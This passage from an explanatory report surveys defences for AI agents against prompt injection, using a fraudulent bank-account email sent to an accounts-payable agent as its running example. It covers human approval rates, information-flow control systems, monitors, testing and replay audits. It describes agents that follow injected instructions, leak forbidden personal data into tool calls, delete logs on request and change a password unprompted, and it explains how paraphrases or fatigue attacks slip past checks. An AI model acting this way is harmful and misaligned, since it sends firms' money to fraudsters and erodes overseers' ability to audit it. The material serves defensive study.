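Prompts in existing products often show less than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. For example, a short command to run a script does not show the script's code.

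### How often approvers catch a bad action

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

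The share of testers who didn't approve the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred and approves them out of habit. But even early in a session, about five testers in six approved it, so fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. They may also have already had a habit of clicking "approve".

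*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found much better detection. People who reviewed individual actions approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. They each saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. People who had written their own permission policies approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the policies referred to them. The policies determined which actions appeared, so this doesn't show that writing a policy made people less careful. But the policies also blocked less overreach overall than individual review did.

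If the agent tries to pay the fraudster in 20% of runs and approvers catch 13.6% of those attempts, the money still goes out in 17.3% of runs. If they catch 60%, it goes out in 8%. Neither catch rate comes from payment clerks, so a firm would have to measure its own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

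Anthropic's alternative is a second model that reviews each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and in a separate evaluation none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using it. Willison accepts that it is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic, which makes the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

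People seem to pay more attention when the decision is less routine. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. The invented firm could likewise pay known accounts automatically and ask its clerks only about new ones. If two of its 200 daily payments involve a new account, a clerk has time to phone both suppliers.

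Attackers may also adapt to human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster could send the firm 50 false changes of bank account in one afternoon and hope that the clerk stops phoning to check them.

### The worst loss and the likely loss

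If action $a$ costs the firm $L(a)$, its permissions determine the worst possible loss from one decision, while its expected loss also depends on the context:

$$\text{worst loss}=\max_{a\in G}L(a),\qquad \text{expected loss}=\sum_{a\in G}p(a\mid c)\,L(a).$$

With the email in the context and the original payment rule, the worst loss on the invoice is 3,200 euros. The agent pays the new account 20% of the time, so the expected loss is 640 euros, assuming the money cannot be recovered and the other actions cost nothing.

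Now suppose the firm allows payments only to accounts in the register, for the exact amount of a verified invoice, and the agent can't edit either record. The agent can still pay, ask a person or hold the payment, and holding it costs a late fee of 40 euros. If an outsider emails the agent that the supplier disputes its own invoice, the chance that the agent holds the payment might rise from 1% to 60%, which would raise the expected loss from 40 cents to 24 euros. The permissions limit the loss to 40 euros, but the email would make that loss 60 times as likely.

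## Can permission depend on where the data came from?

An ordinary permission check treats an account number the same way whether it came from the supplier register or a stranger's email. Having the payment tool take the number from the register fixes this for one argument. A more general remedy is *information-flow control*, in which software records the source of every value, keeps that record with the value as the agent works, and checks it before each tool call. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of this method in 1976, long before AI agents.

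### A rule for the account number

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. The *integrity* label can list everyone who might have written it, and the *confidentiality* label everyone who may read it. When software combines $x$ and $y$ into a new value $z$, the possible writers add up, while only people who could read both may read the result:

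$$W(z)=W(x)\cup W(y),\qquad R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y).$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the second formula with a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the software won't let it reply to Marco by itself, because Alex is the only person on both messages' lists of readers. The software would allow the reply if Priya had copied Marco on her message.

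For the invoice, the possible writers matter more.

| Value | Source | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The clerk's request | The clerk |
| Amount | The invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| Account on file | The supplier register | The staff who maintain the register |
| New account number | The email | Anyone who can email the firm |

The firm now adds a condition to its payment rule:

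$$W(\text{account})\subseteq\{\text{register staff}\}.$$

Without the email, the agent pays the account on file, and the rule allows the payment. With the email in its context, the agent tries to pay the new account 20% of the time. The rule blocks all of those payments, no matter how convincing the email was or how high the model scored the action.

### How labels spread

To apply the rule, the software has to know where the digits in a tool call came from. The model writes them as text, and anything in the context could have influenced them. The cautious solution is to give all of the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read.

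Opening the email then affects every later call. Even if the agent still writes the account on file, the software must treat that number as possibly written by an outsider, so the rule blocks the correct payment too. With the percentages from the first invoice table, the rule would block 70% of runs, including the 50% in which the agent chose the right account.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They added cautious labels and checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With no attack, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

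Keeping the email out of the model's context avoids much of this. Willison's *Dual LLM pattern*, proposed in 2023, does this by having the software store the untrusted text elsewhere and show the main model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can put that name in a tool call, and the software fills in the content just before the call runs. Because the software does the copying, it can track the source of each value exactly. If a task requires reading the text, a second, *quarantined* model with no tools reads it.

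### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the idea strictly. It would handle the invoice like this:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and nothing that an outsider wrote. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the register, pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that executes the program, calls the tools in that order.
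3. When the program needs the amount, the quarantined model reads the invoice and returns a number.
4. The interpreter records the origin of each value and follows it through later steps.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those origins with the firm's rules and either runs the call or refuses it.

The email about the new account can't add a step to this plan, because the planning model never receives it. Injected text on the invoice could at most make the quarantined model return a wrong amount.

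According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL and similar systems guarantee that they will block any tool call that breaks the rules, though they can then ask a person to approve it. The guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are correct. It also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover malicious instructions in a tool's description. It also doesn't cover mistakes that a model makes without any attack.

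The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the data is true. If a forged invoice lists 4,800 euros instead of 3,200, the firm can lose the difference even though every call satisfies the rules.

Planning first also makes the agent less adaptable, since a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. If a supplier writes that it sent the same invoice twice, the agent can't revise its plan in response. Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences, including CaMeL, reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites a completion rate of 0% for CaMeL on the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark where the next step often depends on what the agent has just found. Sequeira and Iqbal are promoting a rival design, but the result is consistent with CaMeL's use of fixed plans.

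### FIDES lets the planner look

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, gives the planning model more options. The model can query the quarantined model about hidden text, or it can read the text directly, in which case everything it writes afterwards gets a less trusted label. FIDES hides a tool result only if showing it would change the context's label, so an entry from the supplier register would stay visible.

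In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and hiding text mainly helped the agent finish more tasks with the checks on.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has to choose its labels before it knows which fields attackers will use. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three attacks against FIDES with checks as successful, but the researchers judged them harmless or wrongly scored. They didn't count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. Altered text could still cost a firm money if a clerk relies on the agent's summary of a supplier's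 email.

These are the shares of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered a good part of the loss in every area except travel, where the rules already allowed most of the necessary calls and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still couldn't complete the tasks that the rules are meant to block.

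Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called *explicit secrecy*. Take two data stores, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secret contents, and let $g$ be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1=_{\text{public}}d_2\ \Rightarrow\ g(d_1)=_{\text{public}}g(d_2),$$

where $=_{\text{public}}$ means that the public contents are the same. Running the same calls on different secrets therefore can't produce different public results. But a secret can still influence which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails a supplier only when the firm is short of cash, the supplier learns something from the email's arrival, whatever the email contains. Preventing leaks of this kind as well would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

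### Tasks that need an outsider's data

In AgentDojo's banking environment, 43.8% of tasks require the agent to see some data before it can choose its actions, compared with 5.0% of office tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rules block the payment. Costa and colleagues count most of these failures as intended behaviour, which is fair for a security test. An accounts department would find the blocked payments harder to accept, since most of its work is making payments requested in documents from outsiders.

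The firm therefore needs exceptions. The supplier decides what to charge, so the amount comes from the invoice. If the firm accepts amounts only from its clerks, a clerk has to type in every one. If it accepts any amount on an invoice, a forger can ask for anything up to the 5,000-euro limit. A better exception would accept the supplier's amount only if it matches a purchase order that the firm's own staff wrote.

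FIDES can also make exceptions for very short answers. The planning model asks the quarantined model a question and forces it to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so a yes or no carries one bit. One bit can't contain an injected instruction, and a rule may therefore accept it from an untrusted source. (Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because few of its tasks needed it.)

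A single bit can still cause serious harm, as in the earlier example of a yes-or-no approval for external release. Suppose the agent uses the quarantined model to check whether an invoice is in dispute. A false yes makes the firm hold the payment and pay a 40-euro late fee. If a false yes could instead release a payment of 3,200 euros, the firm could lose that amount. The firm therefore has to consider the worst action that each answer can trigger.

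### Asking a person less often

A person can also grant the exception. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and gave its planning model the labels and rules so that the model could avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. When the model does need the text, it can ask the user to *endorse* it, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential tool call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

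Endorsement covers the whole email, including any line that the user overlooked. Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command, so reading an email carefully once might well be safer than quickly approving ten separate actions. But a user who misses an injection in the email could approve ten bad actions at once. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this. They counted the requests for help during ordinary tasks and assumed that a person would stop any consequential call that came from an injection.

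To measure how much help an agent needs, they use the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ requests to a person:

$$\text{TCR@}k=\frac{\text{tasks completed with at most }k\text{ requests}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results for $k=0$ were:

| Agent | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks | 35.5% |
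| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

The first row is a different baseline from that of the FIDES experiments. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the drawbacks of label checks by comparing agents that use them with an undefended agent that never had to ask permission. Many real products ask before consequential actions. A firm whose clerks already approve every payment could therefore use labels to save them work. For a firm that lets its agent make payments without approval, the lost tasks are a real drawback, though that firm is also taking the larger risk.

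### Judging each call by its history

Several designs from 2026 try to keep the useful influence of outside data without a fixed rule for each case.

Agent-Sentry, from Sequeira and Iqbal, learns from an agent's earlier runs. It builds a graph showing where each argument came from, and a conventional machine-learning classifier uses the graph to allow a call, block it or mark it as uncertain. Agent-Sentry checks uncertain calls against a list of known argument values, such as accounts the agent has paid before. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's request.

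On its developers' own benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. On the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. The developers' benchmark includes more requests in which the user directly states a sensitive value, such as the account to pay, and these requests are easier to check. All of these rates come from replaying recorded tool calls, so they don't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

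The language model in Agent-Sentry checks for values that come from commands or claims of authority in text that should only describe something. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that this won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks normal but contains the attacker's account number. The bank-account email poses the same problem, because a new number wouldn't be on the list of known values, but a calm, businesslike email might still pass the language model's check.

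*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026) proposes SARA, which separates *action induction*, where outside text leads the agent toward an action, from authorisation. The text may supply details of what the user asked for, such as a file's identifier, but it can't add to the task, so a request like the earlier one to copy in Bob would have no authority.

SARA first derives the permitted operations and recipients from the user's request. A separate model call then checks each tool result for text that urges an action, and SARA records any arguments proposed in that text. When the agent later tries to make a consequential tool call, SARA checks that the user's goal, the preceding steps and each argument support it. If an account number first arrived in an outsider's request, finding it again in a later search doesn't authorize its use.

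| Model and benchmark | Attack success without SARA | With SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.63% |

The agents completed at least as many tasks under attack with SARA as without it. This is a much better trade-off than CaMeL's, but SARA relies on a model's judgement about meaning and doesn't give the same kind of guarantee. The attacks also used only four fixed styles of wording, so the results don't show how SARA would do against attackers who adapt to it.

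SARA could be weaker against a plain statement than against a demand, because it begins its full review only after some text urges an action. If the email asks the agent to pay into the new account, SARA should record the account number and reject the payment, because the clerk never mentioned that account. If the email only states that the supplier has changed banks, SARA may treat this as ordinary information and let the payment through without a full review.

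Labels can also control where data goes. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models invented personal details that they could read but were not supposed to pass on. In 40 of the 90 sessions where the prompt stated a restriction, the models copied at least one forbidden detail into a tool call's arguments. The researchers therefore propose a monitor outside the model that checks each argument's source against the purpose and destination of the call.

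Dong and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying calls based on 12 synthetic sessions. In one test, it blocked all 12 forbidden calls. In another, it blocked all nine forbidden calls and let all three authorised ones run. They acknowledge that this checks that the software works as designed and doesn't estimate how well it would protect a real agent. The monitor recognises exact copies and calculations that a developer has registered, so a paraphrase can get past it. Its approval rule would still be useful to the invented firm. A person's approval applies only to the exact call they saw, so an agent couldn't get approval for one account and then substitute another.

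### Who writes the labels and rules?

Someone has to decide which sources count as trusted and what each tool may accept. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing tools. For each tool, a developer describes the format of its results, writes a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and writes a rule or picks a standard one. A firm with a mailbox and one payment tool could manage this easily, but one with hundreds of tools would have much more to maintain.

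Simple labels save work but are less accurate. The server that connects agents to GitHub can label files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. But if an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the report is labeled trusted too.

Missing labels can be worse, because software may treat unlabelled sources as trusted. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer connected a second mailbox and forgot to label it, the framework would treat every stranger's email as being as trustworthy as the supplier register. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until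 someone added the labels.

Sequeira and Iqbal avoid hand-written rules by learning from past runs, but this can mean learning past mistakes as correct behavior. If the agent once paid a fraudster and nobody noticed, that payment could enter the records as legitimate, and the fraudster's account could join the list of known values.

### False data from an approved source

The payment rule is only as reliable as the supplier register. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change an entry, the new number still comes from the register staff, so the rule allows payments to the fraudster and blocks payments to the supplier's real account.

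If the agent copies the emailed number into the register itself, information-flow control can still block the payment, as long as the number keeps its label. In the model that Costa and colleagues describe, data that a tool writes inherits the labels of the data that went into it, so the saved number would still be labelled as coming from an outsider. But an ordinary database stores the number without the label, so the next time the agent looks up the supplier, the number appears to come from the register. The agent's memory needs lasting labels for the same reason. SARA clears its own records at the end of each task, so they couldn't be used to trace an account number that the agent saved a month earlier.

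A trusted field can also mislead an agent without containing false data. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write, but showed the amounts and dates. It treated both as trusted, even though anyone who can send money to an account can choose the amount. GPT-4o decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, because every value the model had seen was trusted.

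### Use in existing products

By mid-2026, widely used agent software had begun to include these designs, but only as experimental features. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026, and developers have to switch it on. Once on, it hides untrusted text from the main model by default. If a developer turns hiding off so the model can read the text directly, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted, unless the developer explicitly removes it.

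GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has experimental support for checking where data came from, which can be turned on in a setting. It tracks a label for the whole context. When Microsoft described it, it enforced rules for some of the tools on GitHub's own server and didn't yet support other servers. How far other companies have gone is less certain, since a vendor can build such checks without announcing them.

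Microsoft also plans to work with other developers on a proposal to add labels and rules to the Model Context Protocol. With a common format, a mail service could label a stranger's message and a payment service could state which labels it accepts, even if different companies built the two services. Until services do this, a firm that wants its payment rule to depend on where an account number came from will have to write most of the labels itself.

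## How should these agents be tested and monitored?

A firm that has narrowed its agent's permissions and restricted which account numbers the agent may use still needs to know what the agent does within those limits. Tests before deployment can show some of this, but the firm also needs logs and alerts because the mailbox will eventually contain something no tester thought of.

### What a passed test shows

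Suppose the firm runs its accounts-payable agent 300 times and the agent never pays a wrong account. If the agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper end of the failure rates that are still reasonably consistent with the test:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

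If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of runs because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that failed 1% of the time would make about 100 wrong payments in 10,000. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

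The 300 runs may also provide less evidence than it appears. If the firm ran 30 invoices ten times each with random sampling off, the ten repeats will almost always match. The firm has then effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound on the share of invoices that the agent gets wrong is about 9.5%. With sampling on, the repeats give more information about each invoice, but none about invoices outside the test.

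The bound holds only for contexts like those in the test. In the first invoice table, the agent paid the new account in 20% of runs with the bank-account email and in none without it. It would therefore pass any number of tests that left the email out. If ten of the 300 runs included the email, the agent would have an 11% chance of passing all ten, and those ten runs alone would support a bound no tighter than 26%. The problem is worse with fraudsters because they choose what the email says.

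ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that existing security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They recommend evaluating agents continuously and expanding their access and autonomy in phases. The firm could start by letting the agent prepare payments for a clerk to send, then let it make small payments to known accounts.

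### A test plan that varies the context

The agencies also recommend varying the conditions of a test, such as which tools the agent has and whether other agents are present. For an agent that searches a mailbox, the firm should vary the retrieved content as well. For the invoice, it could combine these features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Email about the account | None; states a new number; states it and tells the agent to pay it |
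| Sender | Unknown address; the supplier's usual address; an employee who maintains the register |
| Position of the email | First or last among the passages |
| Register entry | Present; missing |
| Phone-check rule | Present; missing |

Without the email, only the last two features vary, which gives four contexts. Including the email gives another 48. Running each of the 52 contexts 20 times takes 1,040 runs.

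Before the test, someone has to write down which actions are acceptable in each context. If the register entry is missing and a stranger has sent a number, the agent should ask a person. If the employee who maintains the register has sent the new number, using it for the payment may be correct. The test should also count unnecessary questions, because an agent that asked a person about every invoice would never pay a fraudster but would be useless.

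Twenty runs are too few to measure the failure rate in any single context precisely, since even a perfect score leaves an upper bound of about 14% on that rate. But the firm can compare the 520 runs that included the register entry with the 520 that didn't, which gives a much more precise estimate of how much the agent depends on it. The firm should also look at each context separately, because an agent that failed half the time in one context and never in the other 51 would have an overall failure rate of about 1%. If the firm finds a context like that, it could run it a few hundred more times.

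A test result also applies to only one version of the system. The agent may behave differently if the provider updates the model, or if the firm changes the standing instructions or the number of passages that a search returns. Hydari and Iqbal suggest running the agent with a fixed seed or with sampling off as a diagnostic control, to find out whether a change in behaviour comes from the prompt, the tool descriptions, the software that reads the model's output, or the model version. To measure how often each outcome occurs in normal use, the firm has to repeat runs with its usual settings.

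### What a log needs to contain

Suppose the agent passes its tests and later pays 3,200 euros to a fraudster. A basic action log records the time, the agent's identity, the supplier, the amount, the account and the result of the permission check. It doesn't record whether the account number came from the supplier register, so an auditor who sees only this log finds a valid identity making an allowed payment.

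To explain the payment, the firm needs to know what the model received and what the software did with its output.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and decoding settings, including any seed | Whether the firm can repeat the run, and whether the model has changed since |
| The context as sent, in order | Whether the email was in the context and the phone-check rule was missing |
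| Search queries, rankings and document versions | Why the search returned the email, and whether someone has edited the register since |
| The model's output and the tool call that the software made from it | Whether the model wrote the wrong number or the software misread it |
| Tool results, including errors and refusals | What information the agent had before its next step |
| Each permission decision and the version of the rule | Which values the check compared |
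| Retries, summaries and changes to memory | Whether a rule dropped out, or the number carried over from an earlier session |

The exact context sent to the model is the record that firms are most likely to reconstruct instead of saving. A list of the documents the agent opened isn't enough to reconstruct it, because the software may have shortened a document or replaced part of the history with a summary before calling the model.

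Logs get harder to use when several agents share a task. In one of the agencies' scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve an incorrect payment, and their fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. The agencies recommend a unified log of the exchanges between agents. In the accounts department, that log would have to link the form the reading agent filled in to the email it had read.

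The agent must not be able to alter these records. In the agencies' earlier example, an update agent deleted firewall logs because someone asked it to. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes similar guidance by authors from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud business AWS, which sells security products. They want every prompt, tool call and response stored where it can't be changed.

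Even a complete log doesn't prove why the agent chose an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes recording events from establishing that one depended on another. Software can directly log that a document entered the context and that a tool call followed. Establishing that the call depended on the document requires a replay, a removal test or tracking of how information flowed, because it is a claim about what would have happened without the document. Wang and colleagues therefore advise firms to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on being able to replay runs, not on logging individual tokens. This is sensible advice for the accounts department, because the probability of every digit in the account number wouldn't show what the agent would have done if the email had never arrived.

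They also found no mention of any protection that would reveal tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems they surveyed. An auditor who uses such a system has to trust whoever keeps the log.

### Storage, privacy and hidden reasoning

Saving the whole context at every step takes a lot of space, because most agents send the full history each time. If a task has 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the 30 contexts contain 930,000 tokens, but only 60,000 of them are new. The software can store each piece of text once and record which pieces, in which order, made up each context. This reduces the volume by a factor of more than 15, and the firm can still rebuild every context exactly if it also saves the summaries.

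Privacy is harder to deal with. A log that can explain a payment contains the supplier's bank details, and perhaps an unrelated message that the same search returned. It also combines text that the mail system may have kept in separate mailboxes with separate access rules. The firm can restrict who reads full contexts and delete them after a fixed period, but it can't rerun a decision after deleting its context. One compromise is to keep full contexts longer for payments and changes to the register than for searches that led to no action. The firm would then lose some evidence about how a false number first entered the agent's memory.

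The model's reasoning may be unavailable because some products hide it. Without that text, the firm can restart the decision from the beginning but can't resume it halfway through.

But reasoning text is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues classify it as the model's own declaration, not an observation of the calculation that produced the action. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions. If the agent wrote that it had "checked the supplier's details", an investigator would still have to look in the log for a call to the register.

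### Replaying the decision

In a *replay*, an investigator restores the situation just before a decision and lets the agent continue. In a *removal test*, the investigator also takes something away. This is the paired experiment from the earlier section, applied to one incident. For the fraudulent payment, the steps are:

1. Restore the context from just before the payment, with copies of the mailbox and the supplier register as they were then.
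2. Connect the agent to a simulated payment tool, so that the replays don't send real money.
3. Let the agent continue 100 times with nothing changed.
4. Remove the email from the context and the copied mailbox, then let the agent continue another 100 times.

The copies matter because the agent may act differently in a replay. If it searches the mailbox with new words, the original log will have no result for that search.

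The third step is needed even though the firm already knows what the agent did. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows why. It used a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damage reports. A diagnosing model picked one action in a failed run and replaced it. The diagnosis was scored as the success rate over five continuations with the new action, minus the success rate over five continuations with the original action. Without that subtraction, the diagnosis would have received credit whenever the agent happened to recover on a second try.

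Such recoveries are common. Before scoring any diagnoses, Canale and Soulis replayed each of 143 candidate runs five times with nothing changed. They kept the 103 stable runs and dropped the other 40, in which at least two replays ended differently from the original run. The candidates included 78 failures, all on tasks that the agent had also failed in at least two of three fresh attempts, yet 16 of these were still too unstable to keep. The invented firm would therefore learn very little from a single replay.

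Suppose 51 of the 100 replays with the email pay the new account, and 4 of the 100 without it do. (The 4 are possible because an old document in the context also contains that number, as in the earlier temperature example.) The difference and its 95% margin are

$$0.51-0.04\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.51\times0.49}{100}+\frac{0.04\times0.96}{100}}\approx0.47\pm0.11.$$

The email raised the chance of the payment by 47 percentage points, give or take about 11. With only five replays in each condition, the margin of error would be roughly as large as the effect.

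This is strong evidence that the email made the payment much more likely in that situation. If the email never deters the agent from paying the new account, about 47 of the 51 payments, or 92%, would not have happened without it. Replays can't prove that the original payment was one of those 47. The test also doesn't show which sentence in the email mattered, or whether the effect would be the same for another supplier or after a model update. It doesn't show whether the payment was authorised either, because an honest email from the supplier could have the same 47-point effect. Wang and colleagues distinguish between information that influences an action and information that justifies it.

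### When documents interact

Removing the email can also change what else the agent retrieves. In the earlier search example, the email pushed the phone-check rule out of the top three results. If the investigator deletes the email from the context and leaves the gap, the test measures the effect of the email's text. If the investigator deletes it from the mailbox and repeats the search, the rule comes back, so the test measures the combined effect of losing the email and regaining the rule. The first test is more useful for finding out how the model responds to such emails, and the second for deciding whether to filter them.

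Two documents can also overlap or reinforce each other. The table shows made-up probabilities that the agent pays the new account in two cases. In one, two emails both give the new account number and say it is the supplier's. In the other, the first email announces that the supplier is changing banks and the second gives only the number.

| Emails in the context | Both give the same claim | One announces, one gives the number |
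|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 4% |
| First only | 49% | 6% |
| Second only | 49% | 6% |
| Both | 51% | 51% |

When both emails make the same claim, removing either one lowers the chance by 2 points, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. When the emails depend on each other, removing either one lowers the chance by 45 points. Adding the two effects gives 90 points, although the emails together raised the chance by only 47.

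*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method, CAR, that uses *Shapley values* to detect such overlaps and combinations. A Shapley value is a document's average contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. When the two emails overlap, the first email contributes 45 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, an average of 23.5. When they work together, it contributes 2 points if added first and 45 if added second, which also averages 23.5. The two emails' values always add up to the full 47 points, but they are the same in both cases, so the investigator has to compare them with the effects of removing each email alone. A Shapley value well above the single-removal effect suggests overlapping documents, and one well below it suggests documents that work together.

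The number of runs needed to test every combination of documents grows quickly. Ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 102,400 runs. It is usually more practical to remove documents in groups first, such as everything from one sender, and split a group only if removing it changes the agent's actions.

An investigator also can't safely limit the test to documents that look important. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran a search agent on 1,000 questions, then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They also gave a model the question with each document on its own, to see whether the document improved the answer. Across 23,322 observations, the two measures of usefulness were almost uncorrelated (−0.026).

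In 35.7% of the observations, the document helped the agent even though it looked useless on its own. For one question, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming the governor as Linda Lingle didn't mention her party, but the agent needed her name for its next search. Similarly, in the accounts department, an email that only mentions the supplier's new trading name could lead the agent to search for that name and find a fraudster's messages.

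The 35.7% comes from one small model from 2024 and a broad definition of "helpful", so it isn't a general rate. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted a document as helpful if removing it made the answer, the next search or the number of turns worse on balance, even slightly. With a different measure of how useful a document looked on its own, the share was 27.2%. Some of the smallest effects may be chance, even though the agent ran at temperature zero. The result is still a good reason for the test plan to remove some documents at random as well as the obvious ones.

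### Tracing an action to a passage

Removal tests are slow when the agent has read many documents and nobody knows which one to suspect. Attribution methods try to directly find the passage that influenced the agent's decision. Some, such as TracLLM, estimate influence by altering parts of the context and observing how the output changes. Others use the model's attention weights.

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the second kind, AttnLocate. When the model writes a tool call, AttnLocate collects the attention weights from the call's tokens to each token of outside text. It averages them across the parallel *attention heads* in each layer, then combines the layers, counting those about two thirds of the way through the model most heavily. A small trained neural network looks for a continuous stretch of text whose pattern of weights resembles that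 of an instruction the model followed. The software then looks up who supplied that text and flags the call if the supplier lacks the authority for it.

The second network is necessary because models often give high attention weights to tokens that have little influence on the action. Without a training step that corrects for this, the method wrongly flagged 41.7% of harmless calls in one test.

Across ten model configurations and two sets of attacks, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of the calls that unauthorised instructions had guided and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others. The passages it marked had an average overlap score of 0.743 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, marking 20 tokens but starting three tokens too late in a 20-token instruction gives a score of 0.74. On one small Qwen model with its reasoning on, the methods compared as follows:

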